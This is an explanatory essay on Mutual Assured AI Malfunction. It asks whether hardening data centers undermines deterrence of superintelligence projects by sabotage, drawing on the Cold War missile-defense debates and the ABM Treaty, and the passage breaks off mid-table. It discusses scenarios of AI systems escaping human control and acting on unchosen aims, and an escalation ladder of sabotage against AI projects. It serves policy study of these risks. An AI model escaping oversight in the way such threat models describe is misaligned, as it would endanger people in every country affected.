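# Whether defending data centers undermines deterrence of superintelligence projects by sabotage

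## The proposal to deter superintelligence projects by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between great powers, in which any state that tried to win lasting dominance through artificial intelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named the idea and gave its best-known statement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The three want to deter a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without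 suffering one in return.

### Why other states would be alarmed

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that if a state built a superintelligence and kept control of it, the gravest consequence would be military. They distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state with what they call subnuclear dominance could overpower its opponents in most conflicts, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks an entire country's infrastructure, but the opponents' nuclear weapons would still protect them from conquest. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that protection. A state might gain one if its AI found every missile submarine at sea, or designed a missile defense that could stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

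These weapons are speculative, and some may prove impossible. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, base the case less on any one weapon than on the speed of development. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop and field new weapons faster than others could counter them. Most military gaps are harmful but tolerable, but this one might not be. Promises would not help much either. They point out that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

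If the state loses control of the system it has built, the system could act on aims that no government chose, and borders would offer other countries little protection. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is likely if people hand AI research over to AI at full speed with today's safeguards. Many specialists are less sure. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a split between observers who expect automated research to bring rapid acceleration and weaker human control, and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

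A government can worry without settling that dispute. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control rather than fall behind. Other countries would face the same risk without sharing the benefits, so even the racing state's allies would have grounds to object.

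### A description and a recommendation

MAIM refers to two different things. One is a claim about the world as it already is. According to this claim, governments would see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival, their intelligence services could find and penetrate the project, and sabotaging it would be much easier than completing it. A state considering such a bid must therefore assume that someone will disable the project before it finishes. On this account, the great powers can deter one another without a treaty, as long as they recognize the situation they are in.

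Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM differs greatly from nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a rival sabotages the project before it matures. Nobody has to prove who did it, because the prospect of losing the project discourages the builder whoever the saboteur is.

The proposal also recommends ways to keep this standoff from turning into a war. A government might mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a general one, or bomb a data center that only runs consumer chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to make clear in advance which responses they would use and in what order, to improve their cyber capabilities so that they have less need of missiles, and to build data centers far from cities. They also want inspections that could distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary one, and understandings against fortifying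 data centers, modeled on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. They intend the standoff to buy time for verification and, eventually, for a slow, jointly supervised path to superintelligence with negotiated sharing of the benefits, and do not expect it to last for decades.

The description could be accurate even if every government ignored the advice, but the advice is worth little if the description is wrong, and the public evidence for the description is thin. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development, asks why no one has yet observed threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond export controls. Even the 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf were part of a wider war. Perhaps covert sabotage has happened and gone undetected, since training runs also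 go wrong for innocent reasons. Perhaps no government has yet judged a rival's project close enough to superintelligence to justify the risk. MAIM is consistent with either explanation, so the lack of observed threats or sabotage is little evidence for or against it.

### The escalation ladder

The threatened responses form an escalation ladder that runs from covert to openly violent. The first step is espionage to find out what a rival is building, where, and how far along it is. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a project so that its results disappoint. A state that wants a more certain effect, and accepts that the victim will notice, can move to open cyberattacks on a data center or its power supply. Physical strikes come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. The last step is broader hostilities, in which they include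 large-scale attacks on many data centers and threats against assets unrelated to AI. They call any attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack"; "sabotage attack" is a plainer term for the same thing.

MIRI gives two reasons to escalate in steps even if one heavy attack would be enough. Each step leaves the other side a chance to back down, and an attacker who does not know what will work can try milder measures before harsher ones. Hendrycks and Khoja add that attackers can use early, limited attacks to send a message that diplomacy has failed to get across.

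Secrecy makes this last purpose harder to achieve. Covert sabotage depends on going unnoticed, and a builder who blames the damage on faulty equipment hasn't been warned. States could publicize their general readiness to sabotage while hiding particular operations, and Hendrycks and colleagues want that readiness to be common knowledge. But a government that has never seen the threat carried out has only those states' word that they are serious.

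### Intelligence recursion as the red line

Deterrence also requires that rivals have some idea of which act will bring the response. The main example in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. With 10,000 copies, a developer would have a research staff that works around the clock. If this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Because each generation would help build the next, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could catch up. People would also have less time to notice that something had gone wrong.

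MIRI doubts that this line can work, because AI's contribution to research grows gradually and a developer could approach full automation without ever taking a step that plainly justified an attack. It adds that very little margin may remain once a recursion is under way. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, long enough for rivals to intervene, and that deterrence has often worked with imprecise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive. That is a fair reply to the demand for precision, but it does less to answer the worry about detection, because even a state making a deliberately vague threat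 must see roughly what its rival is doing.

In late 2026 the leading companies are partway to this line. METR, an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 10 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on expected future models and its overall pace.

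People are still involved in this AI-assisted research, so it falls short of a recursion. METR's team spent eleven weeks on the question and interviewed roughly fifteen employees, but its estimate of the speed-up still ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. A foreign intelligence service trying to detect a recursion would have to make a similar judgment without the company's cooperation, and might have to use it to decide whether to attack.

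### Why the data center is the natural target

A recursion needs data centers, because running ten thousand copies of an AI researcher takes a great many specialized chips, and their experiments take more. An AI project also consists of people, ideas and model weights (the numbers that encode a trained system). People can move and a developer can keep spare copies of files, but a data center stays in one place.

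A large data center is also hard to hide. Its chips turn the electricity they draw into heat, so it needs heavy cooling equipment and an industrial-scale power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellite imagery to reveal undeclared data centers easily, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier sites are so big and hot that putting them underground would be very difficult. An attacker may not need to reach the chips, because they stop working without power or cooling.

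Leading AI companies also spend far more on computing than on researchers or data. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to future spending on computing at roughly $800 billion. A developer that lost a major site could not simply order another. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chain for the best AI hardware is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

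Data centers are therefore attractive targets, but attacking one would not necessarily end a project. MIRI points out that a developer may spread its work across hardware with different designs and operators, so no single attack would affect all of it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI development may eventually need less centralization and fewer chips. The vulnerability they describe depends on frontier AI being concentrated at a limited number of very large sites.

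### Denial and punishment

How much a successful attack must achieve depends on whether the threat deters by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. For example, some clothing shops attach tags that spill ink when forced off, which ruins the clothes and leaves little point in stealing them. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the act's failure. A driver who parks illegally still gets the space, but the fine can make it not worth taking.

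MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial. Its attacks, from covert sabotage to physical strikes on a data center, threaten the builder with the loss of the project itself. MIRI observes that only broader hostilities, which threaten assets unrelated to AI, move into punishment. Drawing on the deterrence scholar Michael Mazarr, MIRI adds that credible denial tends to be steadier than punishment and less likely to escalate. But denial may have to make failure nearly certain, because a government might go ahead despite rather poor odds if the prize is permanent security or world dominance.

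Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues question why the threat of sabotage would make a state stop. The state loses its project whether it gives up or is sabotaged, but if it continues, it has a chance of winning before the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state has to divert money and effort into protection and has a reason to choose less alarming research methods. If it ignores repeated warnings, its rivals also learn what it intends. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state expecting such a response would race at all costs. Still, most of their reply is about slowing and steering a project, which is less than the "malfunction" in the proposal's name.

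MIRI suspects that sabotage can only delay AI projects. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something spoils it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment program, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and progress slowed but never stopped. MIRI concedes that this is a limited sample, and a game's results depend on what its designers and players assume about real attacks. Delay might be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who hope to hold off destabilizing projects for some years while states work out a more verifiable arrangement.

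A threat of denial is only as strong as the attack's chance of success. A state that relies on punishment can threaten something else if a data center is well guarded, but a state that relies on denial has to stop the project. Anything that protects the project makes that harder, including interceptors around the site, concrete above it, a spare site elsewhere and better network security. These defenses lower the rival's chance of success even if the owner installed them against criminals, terrorists or a war unrelated to superintelligence. If deterrence depends on data centers being vulnerable, defending them could be dangerous.

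## Why missile defense was thought to weaken nuclear deterrence

The idea that a defense can be dangerous comes largely from American debates of the 1960s about anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which try to destroy nuclear warheads in flight. By 1966 the Soviet Union was building such a system around Moscow, the US Army's Nike-X was almost ready for production, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy it. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, opposed using Nike-X to shield American cities from the Soviet Union. He explained his reasons to President Lyndon Johnson in a memorandum late that year. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, he presented them to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as bemused. He made the argument publicly in San Francisco on September 18, 1967.

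### Assured destruction

McNamara believed that fear of retaliation kept each superpower from attacking the other. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara (1967) defined "assured destruction" as the ability to do unacceptable damage to an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and he estimated that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. He used "first-strike capability" to mean the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces, not just the ability to attack first. Neither country had that capability, and he said the United States would never let the Soviet Union get it.

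He assumed that the Soviet government reasoned similarly. If so, missile defenses for American cities, even if meant only to protect them, would leave the Soviet Union less protected against attack.

Missile defense could damage both crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, and arms-race stability, in which neither side's deployments push the other to build more weapons. It might upset crisis stability within hours, while its effect on the arms race would take years.

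### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival has a defense that can stop 100. If the country launches them all, 900 arrive and the defense barely matters. But if the rival attacks first and destroys 900 on the ground, the defense can stop the remaining 100.

| Warheads left to launch | Number that arrive with no defense | Number that arrive if the defense stops 100 |
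| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 (no first strike) | 1,000 | 900 |
| 500 (first strike destroys half) | 500 | 400 |
| 100 (first strike destroys nine-tenths) | 100 | 0 |

The defense subtracts 100 warheads in every row, so striking first spares the rival 900 warheads with or without it (1,000 minus 100, or 900 minus 0). But the defense reduces the number that land after a first strike from 100 to zero. A hundred nuclear explosions would ruin any country, so without a defense even a very successful first strike ends in disaster for the rival, whereas a rival with a defense might escape.

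The country with 1,000 warheads can make the same calculation, so in a crisis its commanders have a reason to launch before they lose their missiles. The rival knows this and therefore has a reason to strike even sooner. Both governments might prefer peace and still end up at war because each fears that the other is about to attack.

The danger depends on the first strike destroying most of the other side's warheads. In the middle row, where 500 warheads survive, 400 still get through, the number McNamara thought would kill over a third of the Soviet population. This is why submarines mattered so much. The United States had 656 missile launchers on submarines, most of them hidden at sea at any time. Interceptors also miss, so a leader could not count on stopping every warhead. But McNamara held that planners must assume the worst plausible case, and a cautious planner may assume the other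 side's defense will work better than its owners expect.

McNamara had already applied this reasoning to the Soviet Union. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* described the most severe threat as accurate Soviet missiles combined with a large Soviet ABM system. The missiles would destroy most of America's land-based Minuteman missiles in their silos, and the interceptors would shoot down the rest after launch. The memorandum projected that the number of Minuteman missiles surviving an attack would fall from 710 in fiscal year 1970 to 90 in 1974, by which time the Soviet Union might have 7,200 interceptors. But America's missile submarines would still survive, and the projection assumed a greater Soviet threat than American intelligence agencies expected.

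An American defense would look equally alarming to Soviet leaders. McNamara estimated that if the United States struck first, Soviet retaliation would kill about 80 million Americans. If the United States had a heavy defense and the Soviets took no steps to counter it, his estimate fell to 5 million.

### The cost of answering a defense

McNamara called it "most unrealistic" to assume that the Soviet Union would not respond. He expected it to build enough new weapons to restore its deterrent. *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967) quotes him explaining that an enemy could defeat any ABM system by sending more warheads, or dummies, than the defenders had missiles to stop.

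Whether it is worthwhile for the enemy to offset a missile defense by adding warheads depends on the relative costs. If stopping a warhead costs $10 million, including radars and interceptors, and adding one costs $5 million, then a defender who spends $1 billion can stop 100 warheads, but the enemy can add 100 more for $500 million. Both countries would then be poorer, and the threat to the defender's cities would be the same as before.

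McNamara's memorandum contained estimates of this kind for a light defense, with local protection for 25 cities, and a heavier one covering 50. It estimated that the Soviet Union would respond by adding 200 mobile missiles to overcome the light defense or 650 to overcome the heavy one. The table gives the estimated American deaths if the Soviet Union started a war in 1976.

| American defense | Investment cost | American deaths, no Soviet response | American deaths after Soviet response |
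| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 100 million | – |
| 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

He warned that the final costs would probably be 50 to 100 percent higher. He also thought that once construction began, cities outside the shield would demand protection too, and that the total cost would be about $40 billion over ten years.

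The cost comparison was less one-sided than McNamara's public remarks suggested, because it depended on how many Americans the Soviet government thought it had to be able to kill. If 22 million was enough to deter the United States, the Soviet Union could offset four dollars of American defense with one dollar of its own. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviet Union would have to spend about $1.67 for every American dollar. McNamara's conclusion therefore relied on Soviet determination as well as on cheap missiles. He thought that a government that considered its survival at stake would offset American defenses even if doing so cost more than the defenses themselves.

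Other officials saw the same prospect as an advantage. In November 1967 Senator Jacob Javits gave a lecture, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *ABM* (1967), that contrasted McNamara's views with those of the Joint Chiefs. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, did not claim to know how the Soviet Union would respond, but he stressed how much it would have to spend to overcome an American system. Forcing an adversary to spend heavily just to keep the ability to strike that it already has can be a reason to build the defense.

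The best evidence for McNamara's prediction was probably his own conduct. Although the Moscow system was due to have only 96 to 128 launchers, he had sped up a new submarine missile, Poseidon, and planned a version of Minuteman with three separately aimed warheads, as a hedge against a much larger Soviet defense and better Soviet missiles. The United States had also spent about $1.2 billion on decoys and other aids for getting past defenses. McNamara said in San Francisco that even "realistically potential actions" by one side set off reactions by the other, in a passage quoted in Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

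The worries about a crisis and about an arms race partly conflict, because an arms race could make a crisis safer. If the Soviet Union answered an American shield with enough new warheads, an American first strike would once again leave too many for the shield to stop. But putting several accurate warheads on one missile not only helps to overwhelm a defense, it also allows that missile to destroy several silos, which makes striking first more attractive again.

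### Defending silos instead of cities

McNamara argued against an ABM system and announced one in the same speech. The system, Sentinel, was a "thin" defense costing about $5 billion, which he justified by the missiles China might have in the 1970s. According to Time's *The ABM*, people joked that it was a defense against American Republicans. *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (Halperin, 1972) calls the speech the most puzzling event in the affair and explains the decision through bureaucratic and domestic politics. Congress and the Joint Chiefs had been pressing Johnson to deploy something.

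After Richard Nixon became president in 1969, he renamed the system Safeguard, planned it for twelve sites, and presented it mainly as a way to protect Minuteman silos. At a National Security Council meeting that March, recorded in Foreign Relations of the United States, Vice President Spiro Agnew asked what good the plan would do if the Soviet Union could still damage American cities. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, replied that the country had no way to limit such damage and relied on its ability to retaliate. Agnew asked whether the plan would add to that ability, and Nixon, Wheeler and Packard said it would.

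This distinction made sense even to people who accepted McNamara's case against city defense. In the earlier example, the country has 100 warheads left after a first strike and its rival can stop all of them. If the country protects its silos well enough that 300 survive, 200 will get through, so the rival has less to gain from attacking first. The rival can still retaliate if it is attacked, because the country's cities are no better protected than before.

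Silos are also much easier to defend than cities. A city defense fails if a few warheads get through, but a silo defense only has to save enough missiles to make an attack pointless. Silos can withstand nearby explosions that would flatten a city, so defenders can wait to intercept until the atmosphere has separated the light decoys from the real warheads. McNamara estimated in his memorandum that a light Nike-X deployment would raise the number of surviving Minuteman missiles in his worst case from 90 to 280 by 1974. The part of the system meant for the silos made up about $660 million of the roughly $4 billion investment.

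The same equipment could defend missile fields or the whole country. About a dozen batteries of Spartan, Nike-X's long-range interceptor, could give some cover to all of it. The National Security Archive notes that Safeguard's missions were essentially the same as Sentinel's, regardless of what Nixon emphasized. A Soviet planner who saw a powerful new radar beside a missile field could reasonably wonder whether it was the first part of a nationwide missile defense.

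Safeguard's supporters answered that the Minuteman missiles were in danger. Gerald Ford, then leader of the House Republicans, warned in *Why a Missile Defense?* (1969) that the Soviet Union was deploying large SS-9 missiles that could destroy the Minuteman force. Opponents doubted that the threat was so close, or that Safeguard would work if it was. One senator, in a floor statement printed in the Congressional Record, cited "scientific skepticism" as a reason to delay deployment while continuing development.

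The Senate Armed Services Committee backed deployment by 10 votes to 7. Canada's ambassador reported home that opponents were filing a minority report against a major defense system, which few observers could remember happening before. His cable, summarized in the University of Toronto's *Washington, DC to External* (1969), suggested that the full Senate might split 51 to 49. It did so on August 6, 1969, when an amendment to bar deployment failed by 49 votes to 51, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55* (1969).

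### What the ABM Treaty allowed

By then the Soviet government, which at Glassboro had seen nothing provocative about defending its territory, was prepared to negotiate. Scholars disagree about whether it had come to accept McNamara's argument or simply feared American technology. The negotiations led to the ABM Treaty of 1972, whose preamble covers both of McNamara's concerns, predicting that limits on defenses will help in "curbing the race in strategic offensive arms" and reduce the risk of nuclear war.

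Each country promised not to defend its whole territory and not to build a base for such a defense. It could have one ABM site around its capital and another at a field of missile silos. Each site could have at most 100 interceptors, far fewer than the thousands of warheads each side would soon have. Under the *Protocol to the Treaty* (1974), each country gave up one of its two sites. The Soviet Union kept Moscow and the United States kept its silo field in North Dakota, though each could switch once to the other type of site.

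The treaty's restrictions on radar may have mattered as much as its limit on interceptors. A country can produce interceptors fairly quickly, but a network of large radars takes years to build, so a government that already had the radars could turn a small system into a national one before its rival caught up. The treaty therefore restricted radars at the permitted sites and required each country to place new early-warning radars on its borders, facing outward, which made them less useful for directing interceptors over its territory. The treaty also banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems, and deployment abroad. Each side would use its own satellites and other means to check the other's compliance, and either could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

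The allowance for capitals doesn't fit the theory neatly, because a capital is a city. One justification is that defending it might also protect the leaders who would have to order retaliation. A simpler explanation is that the Soviet Union already had interceptors around Moscow.

### The dissenters

The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. The two opponents called it immoral for a government to give up a means of protecting its people. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, had developed that objection in *Foreign Affairs* in 1969. He argued that a government should care more about keeping its own citizens alive than about being able to kill the enemy's. Brennan popularized the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, as an insult. He thought the superpowers could both become safer by limiting offensive missiles and building up defenses. McNamara's estimates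 lend this some support, since defenses compete better on cost when the other side wants to be able to do very great damage. But Brennan's plan requires each side to accept limits on its missiles while its rival builds defenses against them, which is when it would most want to build more missiles.

Albert Wohlstetter, who had shaped much of the early American thinking about surprise attack, supported Safeguard as a defense for silos. He disputed the idea of an arms race driven by action and reaction, which he called a "portentous tautology" in 1974. He showed that the Pentagon had repeatedly underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, and that American spending on strategic forces had fallen. McNamara's own memorandum gives an example of such an underestimate, noting at the start that Soviet missile deployment had exceeded the previous year's forecast. Both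 findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the two governments were overreacting to each other. Harold Brown, a later secretary of defense who favored arms control, complained that the Soviet Union built up whether or not the United States did. Arms Control Wonk replies that the two countries were always competing, if not always in step, and that Wohlstetter mostly wanted the United States to compete harder. Wohlstetter's evidence weakens the claim that every deployment causes a matching one, but it does less to weaken the narrower claim that a country will work to get its missiles past a new defense, as McNamara himself did.

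Colin Gray, writing mainly in the late 1970s and 1980s, objected to assured destruction because of America's commitments to its allies. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first. Gray doubted that Soviet leaders would believe this promise if keeping it meant the destruction of American cities. He thought a president with a reasonable missile defense could make the threat more convincingly. Gray had identified a real weakness in assured destruction, but a defense that makes an American first strike more believable to Soviet leaders also gives them more reason to fear one, which brings back the danger in the first-strike arithmetic.

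### After the American withdrawal

The United States announced on December 13, 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect the following June, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. President George W. Bush wanted defenses against states such as North Korea. The United States later installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a full Russian attack.

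Russia responded most directly the day after the American withdrawal by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new weapons and blamed the withdrawal for them. They included Avangard, a glider that maneuvers through the upper atmosphere at very high speed, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with enough range to go around defenses. Another was Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids missile defenses altogether and shares its name with the American missile of the 1960s. China also tested a glider in 2021, which flew partway around the world. The Pentagon's estimate of China's nuclear stockpile rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 by 2024.

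These weapons seem to fit McNamara's prediction, but the withdrawal may not be their only cause. Avangard descends from a Soviet project begun in the 1980s, while the treaty was in force. That counts against blaming the withdrawal, although the project was itself partly a response to President Ronald Reagan's plans for missile defense in space. Russia and the United States also kept reducing their deployed warheads for years after 2002, including under the New START treaty of 2010. China's rapid nuclear buildup came nearly two decades after the withdrawal, and China had other reasons for it, such as fear of precise American conventional weapons and a desire for great-power status. American defenses seem to have influenced the kinds of weapons Russia and China built more clearly than the number.

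### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered plans for a defense against missile attacks of every kind, including those from major powers. The resulting program, Golden Dome, has begun with a more limited defense. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, described two stages. By 2028 the Pentagon is to combine existing systems to defend against attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on national leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, would use newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Protecting leaders so that they can order retaliation is more like defending silos than defending cities, and on its own it should worry Russia and China less.

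Space-based interceptors, which the ABM Treaty would have banned, are more likely to alarm rival nuclear powers. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests of them by August 2026, and flight tests are to begin in 2027. But Guetlein, who leads the Golden Dome program, has said he will not produce them unless they prove affordable and scalable, according to Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome czar signals space-based interceptors not guaranteed, as DoD weighs cost* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the program has broken ground on its first operational site, in Virginia, and held a major test in New Mexico in June.

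The system's cost is hard to judge because no one outside the Pentagon knows quite what the finished system would be. Guetlein puts the program at $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting Trump's full order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Its estimate a year earlier was at most $542 billion, according to TWZ (2026). The Pentagon has refused to brief the office on the design, so its latest figure and Guetlein's may well describe different systems.

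Congress has become more skeptical of Golden Dome. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reported in October that leading senators questioned the program's effectiveness and cost. In November, the Republican-led appropriations committee sharply cut a $17 billion request for the program in its draft bill (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The White House has meanwhile asked for permission to spend $5 billion more under a stopgap budget (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*, 2026).

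Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, consider the project unworkable at any likely budget. Even if they are right, Russian and Chinese planners may not want to count on the project failing. The planners have to decide now on missiles that will still be in service in the 2040s, and they could respond to a defense that the United States never finishes.

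### What the treaty achieved

Historians broadly agree that the treaty helped prevent a race to build nationwide missile defenses, but they differ on how much credit it deserves, because American support for such a defense was already weak. The Senate had come within a vote or two of stopping Safeguard in 1969. Congress voted to close the North Dakota site almost immediately after it became fully operational in September 1975. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow but never extended them into a national system. However, it built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one, and admitted the violation in 1989.

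It is also widely agreed that the treaty did not end the offensive arms race, a hope expressed in its preamble. An accompanying agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile. By 1990 each side had more than 10,000 strategic warheads. The United States had first justified multiple warheads partly as a way to overcome Soviet defenses, but it kept deploying them after the treaty limited those defenses to a single site.

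It is much harder to say whether the treaty made nuclear war less likely. American and Soviet cities were open to missile attack before and after 1972, so there is no Cold War period with effective national defenses to compare against.

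## The argument from missile defense to data centers

In section 4.2 of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues apply the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty to data centers and call for "formal understandings" that states will not fortify them. On this view, a state that put its AI chips under a mountain or behind interceptors would resemble one that built a nationwide missile shield, because both would escape a threat that had kept them in check.

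The phrase doesn't specify what states would have to leave exposed. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* criticized the proposal in April 2025, and a reader defending the proposal in a comment on the essay gave a fuller version. In it, states might agree to keep their chips in a few large sites even after technical progress made that unnecessary, and to disclose how much computing power they have and what they are using it for. Some conditions might not need an agreement, since a state could threaten to attack any rival that started building a large underground data center.

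Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fortification as a warning sign. If a state hardened its projects while refusing demands for transparency, its rivals could take that as confirmation that its intentions were belligerent.

The same reasoning applies to network security. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might advise against the highest standard of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into AI projects and hackers could reach them. Those who favor the race would harden data centers early.

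### The argument in four premises

Hendrycks and colleagues do not set out their case as a formal argument, but it seems to need these premises:

1. States hold back from racing to superintelligence because they expect sabotage to stop their projects.
2. Defending data centers materially lowers the chance that sabotage will succeed.
3. No other threat makes up for the loss.
4. The loss leads either to an unrestrained race or to an earlier strike by a rival.

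If all four premises are true, a state that defends its data centers may end up less safe than before. But if fear of sabotage isn't restraining anyone, defenses cannot weaken that restraint, although they could still make an actual attack less effective. And if rivals have other threats that work equally well, they can use those instead. Premises 1 and 3 concern the deterrent itself, premise 2 is largely about engineering and weapons, and premise 4 is about how governments would respond to the changed odds.

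### Whether fear of sabotage restrains anyone

In his MIRI essay, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The builder must be unable to reach superintelligence without crossing a red line, and rivals must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The builder must believe that its rivals can carry out their threat and that they would. The threatened loss must outweigh what the builder hopes to gain, and the builder's government must respond to potential losses and gains.

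Defending a data center mainly affects whether rivals can carry out their threat to sabotage it, and therefore how much the builder has to fear. Burying one might also make it harder to monitor. MIRI thinks MAIM has trouble meeting several of the conditions for deterrence even if nobody defends data centers.

MIRI objects that the plan for monitoring is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't convincingly threaten to respond when a rival crosses a line if it can't detect the crossing, and it may need inspections to do that. MIRI concludes that the state would have to begin by threatening other things, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and deliberately vague lines, then use dialogue and inspections to make the lines more precise. That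 avoids the circularity only if spies can learn enough at the start to make the threat convincing.

MIRI's other objection, that sabotage only delays projects, matters most if a government pursuing permanent security would accept the delay. Its willingness to do so probably depends on what its rivals are doing in the meantime. Delaney points out that the gap in capabilities matters more than when anyone reaches superintelligence. Suppose sabotage delays a country with a six-month lead by a year. Its project continues, but it has lost its lead, and with it the chance of dominating everyone else. But if both sides are delayed by a year, the leader is still six months ahead.

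In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other, so it isn't surprising that neither gave up. A state with little AI to lose might deter a leader more effectively. Delaney suggests that Russia, because it cannot otherwise compete, could have more reason than China to sabotage American projects.

MIRI allows that cautious leaders might hold back if they expected to lose an enormous investment or start a war, even if the prize looked large enough to justify the gamble. It also sees pressures to continue, because private firms are driving AI development and a government might let them proceed for fear that any intervention would spoil the country's chance of winning.

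A builder may also doubt that its rivals would dare to attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity." They expect officials with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. But they think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were evidently improving itself at a runaway pace, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

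Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither government yet seems to be thinking the way MAIM predicts. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and cyber commands need little excuse to prepare operations against a rival's AI, and that norms adapt to strategic realities. For example, mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. These are good reasons to expect preparations, but weaker evidence that a president would order an attack or that the other side expects one.

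Delaney estimates the chance that the whole process occurs, with the United States as the builder and China as the saboteur. He breaks the process into three steps, each conditional on the ones before.

| Step | Delaney's estimate | His main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | China's awareness of AI will grow, though its establishment may struggle to take such speculation seriously |
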